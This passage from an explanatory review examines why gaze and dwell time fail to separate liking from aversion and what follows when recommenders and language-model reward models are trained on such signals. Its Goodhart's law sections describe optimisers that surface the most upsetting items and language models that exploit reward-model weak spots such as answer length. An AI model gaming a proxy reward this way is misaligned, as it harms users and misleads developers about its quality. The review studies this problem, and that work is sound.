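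The problem with using gaze as a label is the rescaling, which keeps the order of the options but discards whether they are good or bad. Someone comparing two ways to lose money looks longer at the less bad one, just as someone comparing two prizes looks longer at the better one. Similarly, if a chatbot user has to pick between two useless answers, longer gaze may correctly identify the less useless one. A reward model trained on that comparison would learn a real preference, but not that the user wanted neither answer.

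Eum and colleagues suggest two reasons why Armel and colleagues got a different result. The earlier experiment showed the items one after another and fixed the time of the response, which encourages people to judge each item separately. People may also judge differently when they can avoid a bad outcome than when they must accept one. If they can avoid it, they need to know whether it is bad at all, so they may keep the original values. If so, looking longer at a bad option should make people less likely to choose it when they are free to refuse it and more likely when they are not, which researchers could test on the same participants. The two experiments also used different kinds of unpleasant outcomes. A possible loss of about ten dollars from a 40-dollar attendance fee is probably easier to rescale into something tolerable than a revolting food is.

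A simpler possibility is that people decide first and then look at what they have chosen, as Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen argued in 2026. This would explain the missing reversal without any rescaling. Eum and colleagues reply that the bias shows up in looking time added over the whole decision, not only in the last moments. This reply is incomplete because the total includes those last moments, and Mitsuda and Glaholt found that the final look contributed heavily to total looking time in their own task. Whether the look or the decision comes first, an observer sees the person look longer at the option they end up taking.

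### One picture at a time

Wolf and colleagues showed 78 students single pictures of food, which is closer to scrolling through a feed than choosing between two items side by side. In one task, the students looked at each of 80 pictures for as long as they wished and then rated how much they liked it. Longer viewing went with lower ratings. In another task, they could again take their time, but had to decide whether to put the food in a virtual basket that held at most 15 items. Longer viewing went with a higher chance of adding the food to the basket.

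The relationship between viewing time and liking thus reversed depending on how people had to use their answer, even though the people and the type of picture were the same. In two further tasks, the computer set the viewing time, from one to eight seconds, and viewing time then had no significant relationship with either ratings or picks. This is evidence against the idea that looking at something makes people like it, at least for single pictures of ordinary food.

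Scrolling resembles the rating task in that people can approve of as many posts as they like, but people scrolling don't expect to score every post. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would dwell longer on posts they like or on posts they dislike. It does show that the direction can change with the task, even when nothing on the screen is frightening or disgusting.

### Threat holds the eyes and disgust repels them

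When people have no decision to make, unpleasant pictures can hold their gaze about as well as pleasant ones. In *I've Seen Enough!* (Armstrong, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), people saw an emotional picture beside a neutral one for 12 seconds and could look wherever they liked. In one experiment, 84 students saw four kinds of emotional picture. Looking equally at the emotional and neutral pictures would give each 50 percent of the looking time. The table gives changes in percentage points, and "none clear" means the change was not statistically significant.

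| Emotional picture | Share of looking time | Change per second | Change per repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of happy people | 63% | none clear | +1.3 |
| Attacking dogs | 60% | −0.9 | none clear |
| Suicide scenes without gore | 56% | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Feces and vomit | 41% | −2.1 | −2.6 |

The students' total looking time did not differ significantly between pictures of happy people and pictures of attacking dogs, although they rated the dogs as far less pleasant. A system that ranked these pictures by dwell time would treat the two kinds nearly the same. It would do better with pictures of feces and vomit, which people avoided looking at overall, a behavior psychologists call oculomotor avoidance.

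People do look more at disgusting pictures at first. In Armstrong and colleagues' other experiment, 127 adults saw pictures of bodily products, such as mucus and feces, or of spoiled food. During the first second, about 60 percent of their looking went to the bodily products. That share then fell by about 1.8 percentage points per second, to roughly 40 percent by the end, and it fell faster among people who found the pictures more disgusting. The average over the full 12 seconds was exactly 50 percent. That average alone would suggest that the pictures had no effect on attention, because the early looking and the later avoidance canceled out.

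Armstrong and colleagues interpret the early looks as useful because a person has to see what and where an infectious thing is to avoid it. After that, in their view, more looking only prolongs the unpleasantness. They also describe a 2015 experiment by Bradley, Costa and Lang, in which people saw pairs of pictures for three seconds. Every kind of emotional picture drew the eyes during the first second. By the last second, people looked more at nudes they found desirable than at neutral pictures, but no other kind of emotional picture kept this advantage. Violence and mutilation got about as much looking as neutral pictures, while contamination and nudes the viewer did not find desirable got less. Someone who scrolls past a post in a second may therefore move on before their looking time can show whether they were attracted or repelled.

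Viewing time can also separate liking from aversion when people see the same pictures again. In six experiments by Kron and colleagues (2014), which Armstrong and colleagues review, people controlled how long each picture stayed up. On first viewing, they kept both pleasant and unpleasant pictures up longer than neutral ones. On second viewing, they spent longer on the pleasant pictures than the unpleasant ones, and their ratings of valence predicted how long they looked. People seem to favor pleasant sights only once they know what they are looking at, which is a problem for feeds because most of what they show is new.

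*Forever yuck* tested 104 people in the first of its three experiments and found that they avoided a disgusting picture just as much after 24 long exposures to it. *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* (2026), however, found that parents do get used to disgusting things, but only after they begin to wean their children. A parent who looks calmly at a dirty nappy has not come to like it. It also isn't certain that disgust itself makes people look away. The disgusting pictures in the experiment with 84 students were also the most unpleasant, so strong unpleasantness of any kind might have had a similar effect. But how disgusting people found a picture predicted their looking away better than how unpleasant they found it.

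Threat produces less consistent behaviour. *Eye-tracking analysis of attentional disengagement in phobic and non-phobic individuals* (2024) cites a review by Armstrong and Olatunji, which found that anxious people fix on threatening things sooner than on neutral ones when looking freely at a scene, and are slower to look away from a threat when searching for something else. But some people avoid looking at threats. In *Eye-tracking evidence of an association between social anxiety and avoidance* (2026), Dietel, Wenk and colleagues showed 108 healthy women angry and disgusted faces and social scenes, each paired with a neutral picture, for eight seconds. More socially anxious women were no quicker or slower to look at the threatening pictures, but social anxiety was associated with avoiding threatening faces. In *Anticipatory attentional avoidance in learned threat associations* (2026), people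 without any disorder looked away from a cue they had learned to associate with an upcoming threat. A short look at a threat might therefore reflect either indifference or strong aversion.

### Choosing to see something unpleasant

People sometimes want to look at unpleasant things, as when they choose to watch horror films or read about murders. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, studied this morbid curiosity by letting people decide what to see. In the first of three studies, 50 students saw two small pictures side by side for two seconds, then picked one to view full-screen for four seconds. Some of the negative pictures showed violence or death among several people, such as a man being beaten in a subway. Others showed injuries in close-up or dangerous animals.

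The students picked scenes of violence among people over neutral pictures, such as plants and household items, 62 percent of the time. They picked the injuries 43 percent of the time and the animals 35 percent. In a later study, people chose from written descriptions instead of small pictures. They picked violent social scenes over neutral social ones 67 percent of the time and over positive social ones 47 percent of the time. They still picked close-ups of injuries about a third of the time.

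The students' choices are a serious objection to treating the stare at a car crash as a malfunction of attention that a well-designed feed should ignore. Some of the people who stare would choose to do so if asked, and a feed that hid all such material would go against their wishes. The students could not decline both pictures, and a dull alternative may have made the violent one more tempting. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might shock them. But these points explain only some of the choices, since students who were offered a neutral picture could have avoided the violence by picking it.

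People can be curious about something without enjoying it. Oosterwijk cites earlier work that describes morbid curiosity as wanting without liking, and an experiment by Turner and Silvia in which people found disturbing art both unpleasant and interesting. So a person who chooses to see a beating wants to see it, but a system that recorded the choice as liking would mistake an unpleasant experience for a pleasant one. The choice also doesn't show whether they endorse having been shown it, and their view on that might be different ten minutes later.

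Oosterwijk also warns against inferring curiosity from viewing time, because anxious people find it hard to look away from what they fear. Her participants knew roughly what they would see and could decline it. An autoplaying video gives viewers no such preview, and dwell time starts to accumulate before they have decided whether to watch.

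## How does an unsigned signal mislead a learner?

An algorithm that learns from attention has to work backwards from a reading to what the person felt. Let $v$ be the valence of an item for one person, and let the attention reading be

$$A = g(v) + \text{noise},$$

where $g(v)$ is the average reading for an item of that valence. If the signal is perfectly unsigned, then $g(v) = g(-v)$. The crash video at −6 and the family reunion at +6 have the same average reading, and if the noise is also alike for both, every possible reading is equally likely for either. By Bayes' rule,

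$$\frac{P(+6 \mid A)}{P(-6 \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid +6)}{P(A \mid -6)} \times \frac{P(+6)}{P(-6)}.$$

The middle fraction is always 1, so the readings never change the odds. If +6 and −6 were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after a million readings. More readings help estimate how far $v$ is from zero, but not which side of zero it is on. Statisticians say the sign of $v$ is not identifiable.

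The algorithm may have other information. A model that receives the video as well as the dwell time can learn to recognise crashes, and its training text may contain plenty of evidence that people find them horrible. In that case, the sign comes entirely from the text.

The problem can persist even with a better signal. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that receive feedback but no reward, and have to work out what the feedback means. In one of its examples, a person imagines a number, the system displays a guess, and a brain scanner records the person's reaction. The method can sort the reactions into two groups but cannot tell which group means "right", because the same recordings would also fit a situation in which right and wrong were swapped. To tell the groups apart, the developers need an outside fact, such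 as that random guessing is usually wrong. If the system's decoder rates random guesses as mostly right, it must have the two groups reversed.

In that example, the brain reacts differently to right and wrong guesses, so one outside fact is enough to identify which reaction is which. A perfectly unsigned signal does not separate liked items from disliked ones, so one fact is not enough, and the developers need some way to find the sign of each item.

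### Two valences for one reading

Real signals often lean one way, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people look at a neutral item for 2 seconds and that dwell time in seconds follows the curve

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} 2 + 1.5v & \text{for pleasant items} \\ 2 + 2|v| & \text{for unpleasant items.} \end{cases}$$

A dwell time of 5 seconds could come from an item with a valence of +2 or −1.5. Averaging over many viewings removes the noise but doesn't show which valence is correct. If valence runs from −3 to +3, pleasant items produce dwell times of at most 6.5 seconds, so a longer dwell time must come from an unpleasant item. Any dwell time between 2 and 6.5 seconds could come from either a pleasant or an unpleasant item, and the better guess depends on how common each kind is. A second measure with a differently shaped curve could sometimes determine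 the sign, if the algorithm had the shapes of both curves.

When the curve bends back down, as it did for the pictures of feces and vomit, a short look also has two explanations.

### Ninety mild items and ten terrible ones

Suppose a catalogue of a hundred items follows the same invented curve. Ninety are mildly pleasant, with valences spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people look at them for 2 to 3.5 seconds. The other ten have a valence of −3, and people look at them for 8 seconds. A developer who tests dwell time on the ninety will find that it tracks liking perfectly. If the developer then sets the system to maximize dwell time, it will show only the ten unpleasant items.

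The items in this catalogue have an average valence of 0.15. Dropping the fifteen with the shortest dwell times raises the average slightly, to 0.16, because those fifteen are all dull. Keeping only the fifty with the longest dwell times lowers it to 0.02, and keeping only the top ten lowers it to −3. Average dwell time rises at every step, so the developer sees only improvement, even after average valence starts to fall.

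Testing on all hundred items would have exposed the problem, since the correlation between dwell time and valence across the whole catalogue is about −0.87. In a large catalogue, bad items may be too rare for a random check to find. If one item in ten thousand is terrible, a random check of a thousand items will miss all the terrible ones about nine times in ten. But a catalogue of a million items contains about a hundred terrible ones, and a system that searches for the longest dwell times will find them. A proxy that works on mild material can therefore fail when an optimiser searches for extreme values.

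### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the mildest, the measure contains some error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have been lucky and are good, but not as good as their scores. The ninety-and-ten catalogue is an example of a worse kind, which the paper calls extremal, where the relationship between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range but changes beyond it. Longer looks go with better items between 2 and 3.5 seconds, but looks of 8 seconds go with the worst items.

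The damage depends on how the signal's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the true goal plus an error and study what happens as a system selects more strictly by that measure. If the errors follow a bell curve, selection stays useful even when it is fairly strict. If very large errors are more common than that, strict selection can backfire even when the measure correlates closely with the goal. They roughly estimate that a measure with a 0.9 correlation may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than about the top half, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

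Those estimates assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the item is. With an unsigned signal it has everything to do with it. If the signal is $|v|$ and the goal is $v$, the error is

$$|v| - v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for pleasant items} \\ 2|v| & \text{for unpleasant items,} \end{cases}$$

so the worst items get the largest errors, all in their favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that when extreme errors are likeliest for the worst outcomes, optimising the measure can make the result worse without limit. This holds even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

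Suppose people like half the items in a catalogue and dislike the other half just as strongly, and the signal is perfectly unsigned. However strictly the system selects, the average valence of its picks stays at zero. The picks only become more extreme, until the feed consists of things people adore and things they detest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) would class this as a weak case, because the goal stays below its maximum however far the optimisation goes. In a strong case, such as the earlier catalogue with ninety and ten, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. In a benign case, the measure becomes less and less informative among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising.

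Optimising gently is not a reliable fix when dwell time is the only signal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that true reward commonly rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy, and derives a rule for stopping before the fall. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can point in different directions. Someone who has only dwell times has no basis for setting that limit, because dwell time and true reward point in opposite directions for unpleasant content. Stopping early can also give up real improvements.

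More capable optimisers make the problem worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a slightly wrong objective does much worse than one that behaves at random, while a system with the right amount of capability does some good. The small catalogue shows the same pattern, where random choice gives 0.15 and perfect optimisation gives −3. The proof's conditions concern complex environments and extreme competence, so they do not apply directly to an ordinary feed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a related conclusion about objectives that count only some of the things a person values. When resources are limited, endlessly optimising such an objective can drive the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low, though letting the person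 revise the objective over time can help.

A language model can produce worse output than a ranker, because it can write new text while a ranker can only show items that somebody has posted. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes language models toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

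### Feedback loops

The items a system shows determine what it learns next. Once the ten terrible items fill the feed, the system logs 8-second looks at them and collects no more data on the other ninety. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) points out that tests on old logs cannot detect this, because the new system's choices don't affect the data in those logs.

Exposure can also change what people want. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a user's stated preference drifts toward whatever they have already seen, and the developers underestimate the drift. Across 100,000 versions of a simple recommender, the developers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, yet the version it ranked highest had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this only as a sign that nobody can rule out the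 danger, not as evidence about real products.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies users whose interest in an item shifts slightly each time they click on it or ignore it. Under mild conditions, showing the item repeatedly pushes their interest to an extreme in one direction or the other. Jiang and colleagues found that this happened fastest when the system predicted the user's interest accurately and slowest when it recommended at random. Adding new items and limiting how often each one appears can prevent this drift to extremes.

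Clicks in that model have a sign, since a user who comes to dislike an item stops clicking and the system moves on to something else. An unsigned signal would remove this correction, because growing aversion would raise the reading just as growing interest does.

Content creators also respond to the signal. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement either by improving their work or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Users in the model refuse anything that would leave them worse off overall, yet ranking by engagement can still serve them worse than choosing at random among the items they would accept. Creators who invest more in quality also tend to use more tricks.

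Feedback loops do not always narrow what each person sees. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender* (2025) found that individual customers in a simulated shop came to buy a wider range of items, even as total sales concentrated on fewer items. But purchases cost money, so they are better evidence of wanting something than a long look is.

### Personalisation

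Averaging over many people offers some protection from an unsigned signal, and personalisation removes it. Suppose 95 percent of viewers are indifferent to a spider video and look at it for 2 seconds, while the other 5 percent are horrified and stare for 8. The average is 2.3 seconds, so a system that ranks by the average will place the video below a mildly pleasant clip that everyone watches for 2.75 seconds. But if the system predicts each person's dwell time instead, it will show the spider video to the people who fear spiders, because they look at it longest.

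The system might spare people who look away from what frightens them, as the more socially anxious women tended to do in the study by Dietel and colleagues. But it would show more of what frightens them to people who cannot look away, and it would do this more reliably as its predictions improved.

Personalisation is harmful here only because the signal doesn't separate liking from aversion. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes the opposite danger, too little personalisation. In its model, most users prefer popular items, a few love a niche, and people choose whichever option they value most. A system that maximises engagement may never show niche items, so it never learns who loves them. Mixing in some niche items at the start, then adapting to each user's choices, raised users' benefit by about 51 percent in one version of the model and reduced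 engagement by 1.2 percent. Learning about individuals helped because a choice in that model shows what the user values. If the same system learned from dwell time instead, it would find the items each user loves and the items each user fears, but couldn't tell them apart.

### Novelty, length and difficulty

Novelty, length and difficulty also hold attention, whatever the valence. A fuller equation would be

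$$A = g(v) + h(\text{novelty, length, difficulty}) + \text{noise}.$$

An optimiser can raise $A$ through $h$ without changing $v$, and padding an answer is usually easier than improving it. Ordinary data can hide this because informative answers are often long, so length may predict quality quite well until someone trains on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that a reward model may then use length as a shortcut, and selecting for its score will produce longer answers that are no better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part, and gives a small example in which the reward looked predictive before training, but training on it made acceptable answers rarer.

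Developers can correct for length by dividing dwell time by the time a typical reader would need. Difficulty is harder to remove, because the same paragraph can be hard for one reader and easy for another. Even if developers removed all of $h$, they would be left with $g(v)$, which two different valences could produce.

### When people consume more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse a different reason why engagement can mislead. They compare a social media platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may have been hoping the bowl would be taken away.

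Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability $p$, which they call the moreishness of the content. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to leave. It still wants more after each item with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, items are worth $b$ each on average, and after that they are worth nothing. Every item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session is

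$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the expected net value to the thoughtful self is

$$\frac{b - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they went on to consume anyway. If the total value would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away from the platform altogether. With $b = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the results are:

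| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Sessions grow longer as the user gets less out of them, until the user suddenly leaves. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish this from real improvement. Starting from the top row, it could double sessions to ten items by raising either $q$ or $p$. Raising $q$ to 0.9 would double the net value from 10 to 20, while raising $p$ to about 0.83 would halve it to 5.

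Moreish content, which people find hard to put down, may also be worth more to them. Engagement and value then rise together for a while before they diverge. Aside from moreishness, engagement can favour content that takes longer and is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

Users can try to correct the platform by declining content they don't want, even when it would hold their attention. In an example from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), someone wants calm music for work but listens longer to other music. If they listen to the other music for twice as long, they have to decline it more than half the time before an algorithm that maximises listening would do better by offering calm music.

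The guest doesn't endorse eating so many crisps, though each one may taste good. A perfect valence sensor would record pleasure until the bowl was empty, so the host would still refill it. The crash video is a simpler case because the viewer may dislike it while watching, and a valence sensor would detect that. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an unwanted item only wastes the user's time, but an upsetting video can do worse harm. A feed can easily have both problems, and a valence sensor would fix only the problem with the crash video.

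### When an unsigned signal is harmless

If every candidate is pleasant, only the pleasant side of the curve applies, so a dwell time of 5 seconds has to come from an item at +2. Choosing the longest look then means choosing the best item, as it did among the ninety. A digital photo frame that shuffles its owner's favourite pictures could safely favour the ones that draw the longest looks. If every candidate is unpleasant, the signal works equally well, but a system has to choose the shortest look to find the least unpleasant option.

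An unsigned signal is also fine when it does not matter whether people like or dislike what they see. For example, a carmaker testing a warning light only needs to know whether drivers notice it.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar condition for engagement. Maximising it comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all content is worth roughly the same. Both guarantees depend on knowing what is in the catalogue, and that knowledge has to cover everything the optimiser can reach and apply to the person who will see it. The owner of the photo frame has already checked every picture in it, but nobody can check everything in advance for a system that generates its own content.

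## What happens when models are trained on gaze and mouse movement?

Researchers have begun to train models on gaze and mouse movement, mostly using ordinary questions and pictures. How much their results show about signals that do not separate liking from aversion depends on what determined whether attention counted as positive or negative, whether the material included anything frightening or repellent, and whether anyone optimised a model hard against the signal.

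### Training on how people read chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, spent at least 90 seconds on each and asked at least three questions. In 695 comparisons, a worker saw answers from two AI models side by side and said which was better, while the website logged the worker's gaze and mouse movements. The researchers kept the data from 59 of the 83 workers, excluding those who wrote weak summaries of their conversations.

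The researchers used the logs to compute features such as how long the gaze and the mouse stayed on each answer and how far the worker read into it. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features and the lengths of the question and answers. They then used its predictions on comparisons outside its training data as the labels for DPO.

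They trained eight language models this way, none larger than about 4 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows how much higher the answers scored after DPO than before.

| Source of the labels for DPO | Accuracy in predicting choices | Gain in judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that reads only the text | 55% | 0.12 |
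| Classifier with gaze but no mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Classifier with mouse but no gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Classifier with both | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse version is probably ahead, but the other four are hard to tell apart. The most accurate classifier did not produce the best models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with both signals picked up noise from the webcam gaze data, and that this made the models worse at writing longer answers.

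The workers' own choices did no better than the text model, which is odd because the classifiers were only imitating those choices. The researchers attribute this to the confidence a classifier gives with each prediction, since the version of DPO they used gives confident predictions more weight. The workers' choices came without confidences, so they needed a different version. This could explain why the classifiers' predictions worked better than the choices themselves, but not why the mouse helped more than gaze, because both of those classifiers gave confidences.

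The accuracy of 64 percent is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was 61 percent. Some of the difference may be a real benefit of removing useless features, but the experiment cannot show how much.

Human raters also scored one of the eight models on its answers to 30 prompts, with two workers rating each answer. They rated its answers 0.38 points higher overall after DPO. This supports GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, but the workers saw the version trained with both signals, not the more successful version trained with mouse movement alone.

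The training optimized only weakly for the signal. DPO made one pass over a fixed set of answers written by larger models, so the small models could not generate new kinds of answers and be rewarded for those that kept the reader's mouse on them longer. Chang and colleagues point out that another round of training would require showing people the new answers, because the classifier cannot score an answer that nobody has read.

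### Do people spend longer on answers they like?

Chang and colleagues took this assumption from an earlier paper on recommender systems, and their data partly support it. The further a worker read into the right-hand answer, the more likely the classifier was to predict that they preferred it, although the effect levelled off for people who had read very little or a lot. Time-based features were among the most useful.

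In a laboratory study, by contrast, readers spent more time per word on answers that had been ranked lower. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, rated each and picked one. The answers came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the replies. Readers' eyes also stopped more often on each word of the lower-ranked answers. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they remained among answers on which all three readers in a group agreed.

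The higher-ranked answers also had more words, so total time and time per word can rank answers differently. If someone reads a 60-word answer at 0.5 seconds a word and a 40-word answer at 0.6 seconds a word, the longer answer gets 30 seconds and the shorter one 24. A system that uses total time will favour the longer answer, while one that uses time per word will favour the shorter one.

Readers may have slowed down because the lower-ranked answers were confusing or wrong, or they may have skimmed the longer answers. Word length does not explain the result, because the higher-ranked answers had longer words, which usually take more time to read. Whatever the cause, a developer who assumed that slow reading means liking would, on average, have labelled the lower-ranked answers as the preferred ones.

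The layout of the page affects the signal too. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, workers read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. The mouse followed the gaze closely only when answers were long enough to need scrolling, which requires the pointer to be over the text. Mouse data may therefore be useful partly because it records how far people scrolled, and it might be much less useful on a website that showed answers in full without a scrolling box.

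The mouse version's models wrote answers about 11 percent shorter after DPO than before, so they did not succeed simply by padding them.

In other conversations, workers saw one answer at a time, as most chatbot users do, and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. On 248 of these comparisons, the classifier with both signals was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model that used only the text. The traces helped about as much as when the answers appeared side by side.

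The traces were much less useful for predicting how workers rated a single answer. When workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5, a random forest using the traces explained only about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Some workers scored more generously than others, and few varied their scores much within a session, which made the scores hard to predict. A developer could use the traces to guess which of two answers a user preferred, but the traces would give little indication of whether either answer was good.

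### Choosing between AI images

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory eye tracker and a simpler task. Thirty people made 1,800 choices, each between two AI images generated from the same text prompt, taking an average of 11 seconds per choice. They looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds, a difference of about 8 percent.

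A classifier that used looking times, fixations and return visits, but not where the person looked last, correctly predicted the choices of people outside its training data 68 percent of the time. The last fixation alone predicted choices correctly 76 percent of the time, as expected from the gaze cascade. The first fixation predicted choices no better than guessing.

The viewers' own choices indicated whether their attention was positive or negative, and the images showed everyday objects, people and places. The researchers also removed pairs with severe artefacts, the glaring errors that image generators sometimes make, so that viewers would compare subtle differences in quality. This suited their purpose, but it removed some of the images most likely to hold attention for a bad reason. A hand with seven fingers might hold a viewer's attention because it is wrong, and the experiment cannot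 show whether viewers would have looked longer at such an image and then rejected it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did not train an image generator on their data, and they say it would be premature to train a reward model on gaze alone. Gaze predicts people's choices with modest accuracy and shifts toward the choice only about a second before they answer, so a developer gains little by predicting the answer instead of asking for it.

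The researchers see more promise in using gaze to estimate how sure people are of their choices. Viewers with low confidence switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for viewers with high confidence, and the number of switches predicted with 66 percent accuracy whether someone was highly confident. A developer could use this to give uncertain choices less weight in training. Gaze would not need to distinguish liking from aversion here, because the person has already said which image they prefer.

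### Gaze predicted from the text

Most attempts to add gaze to reward models use synthetic gaze instead of recording people as they read the answers. Synthetic gaze comes from a model trained on eye-tracking recordings to predict how long people would look at each word of a new text. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025), for instance, used both real and synthetic gaze to improve a model's judgements of grammar.

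*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GazeReward method. A gaze predictor takes the prompt and the answer and estimates measures such as total reading time for each word. The reward model receives these estimates alongside the text and is trained in the usual way, on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better.

GazeReward raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 in picking the better answer from 65.5 to 71.5 percent on OASST1. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people had rated for helpfulness, the best version of the same model rose from 53.3 to 62.4 percent. The largest gain was on RewardBench, a test of chat, reasoning and safety, where a reward model built on Mistral rose from 41.2 to 60.5 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent, so nearly half of that gain only brought the model up to chance.

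These gains cannot come from what any particular reader felt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the synthetic gaze is

$$s = f(x, y),$$

where $f$ is the fixed gaze predictor. Someone who knows the text already has everything needed to compute $s$, so

$$P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y, s) = P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y).$$

If one person reads an answer with delight and another with horror, the predictor gives the same reading times for both, because synthetic gaze contains nothing about the user. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that synthetic gaze raises no privacy concerns, and the reason is the same.

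Synthetic gaze can still help a reward model that does not make full use of the text. The reward models in these experiments trained on only about 6,000 pairs from each collection, so they might benefit from a hint about which words usually take effort to read. But they were compared only with a reward model that had no such hint, and a simpler hint might have worked as well. For a related experiment in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) trained a gaze predictor that explained 35.5 percent of the variation in reading times on new texts, while word length and word frequency alone explained 31.4 percent.

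In their laboratory study of OASST1 answers, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran a gaze predictor on the answers their participants had read. The synthetic gaze differed less between higher- and lower-ranked answers than the recorded gaze did. Among the answers on which readers agreed, none of the differences in synthetic gaze was statistically significant.

Lee, Kim and colleagues improved on GazeReward by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours (*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, 2026). They did this because people take in some letters on either side of where they are looking, and more on the right than on the left when reading English. Accuracy rose from 68.4 to 74.7 percent on OASST1, from 59.5 to 62.6 percent on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7 to 74.2 percent on UltraFeedback, which is rated by AI. The baseline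 already used synthetic gaze, so these gains are in addition to any from GazeReward itself.

The resemblance to human reading may not explain the improvement. In a further test on OASST1, spreading the reading times equally in both directions gave 74.2 percent, almost as good as the 74.8 percent from the lopsided version. The baseline's accuracy also varied a lot between training runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the values makes the reward model less sensitive to errors in the gaze predictions for single words.

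### Letting the reward model supply the sign

A better reward model does not guarantee a better chatbot, and neither GazeReward nor the work by Lee's team included training a chatbot. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) did so, using GazeReward in full reinforcement learning. They also tested a method that uses predicted gaze differently.

A reward model normally gives one score for a whole answer, which does not show which words earned it. The new method divides the score among the words (strictly, the tokens, which may be parts of words) according to how long people would probably look at each. If $R$ is the score for the answer and $t_i$ is the predicted reading time for word $i$, on the predictor's own scale, that word receives

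$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}.$$

If the three words of an answer have predicted times of 0, 1 and 2, their shares are about 9, 24 and 67 percent. When $R$ is 2, the words receive rewards of about 0.18, 0.49 and 1.33. When $R$ is −2, they receive penalties of the same size.

The gaze predictor therefore determines only each word's share of the reward $R$, while the reward model, which was trained on people's stated preferences, determines whether $R$ is positive or negative. If an answer contains an insult that people would stare at and the reward model gives the answer a negative score, the insult takes most of the penalty. The chatbot cannot raise its total reward by writing words that people would look at longer, because the shares always add up to $R$.

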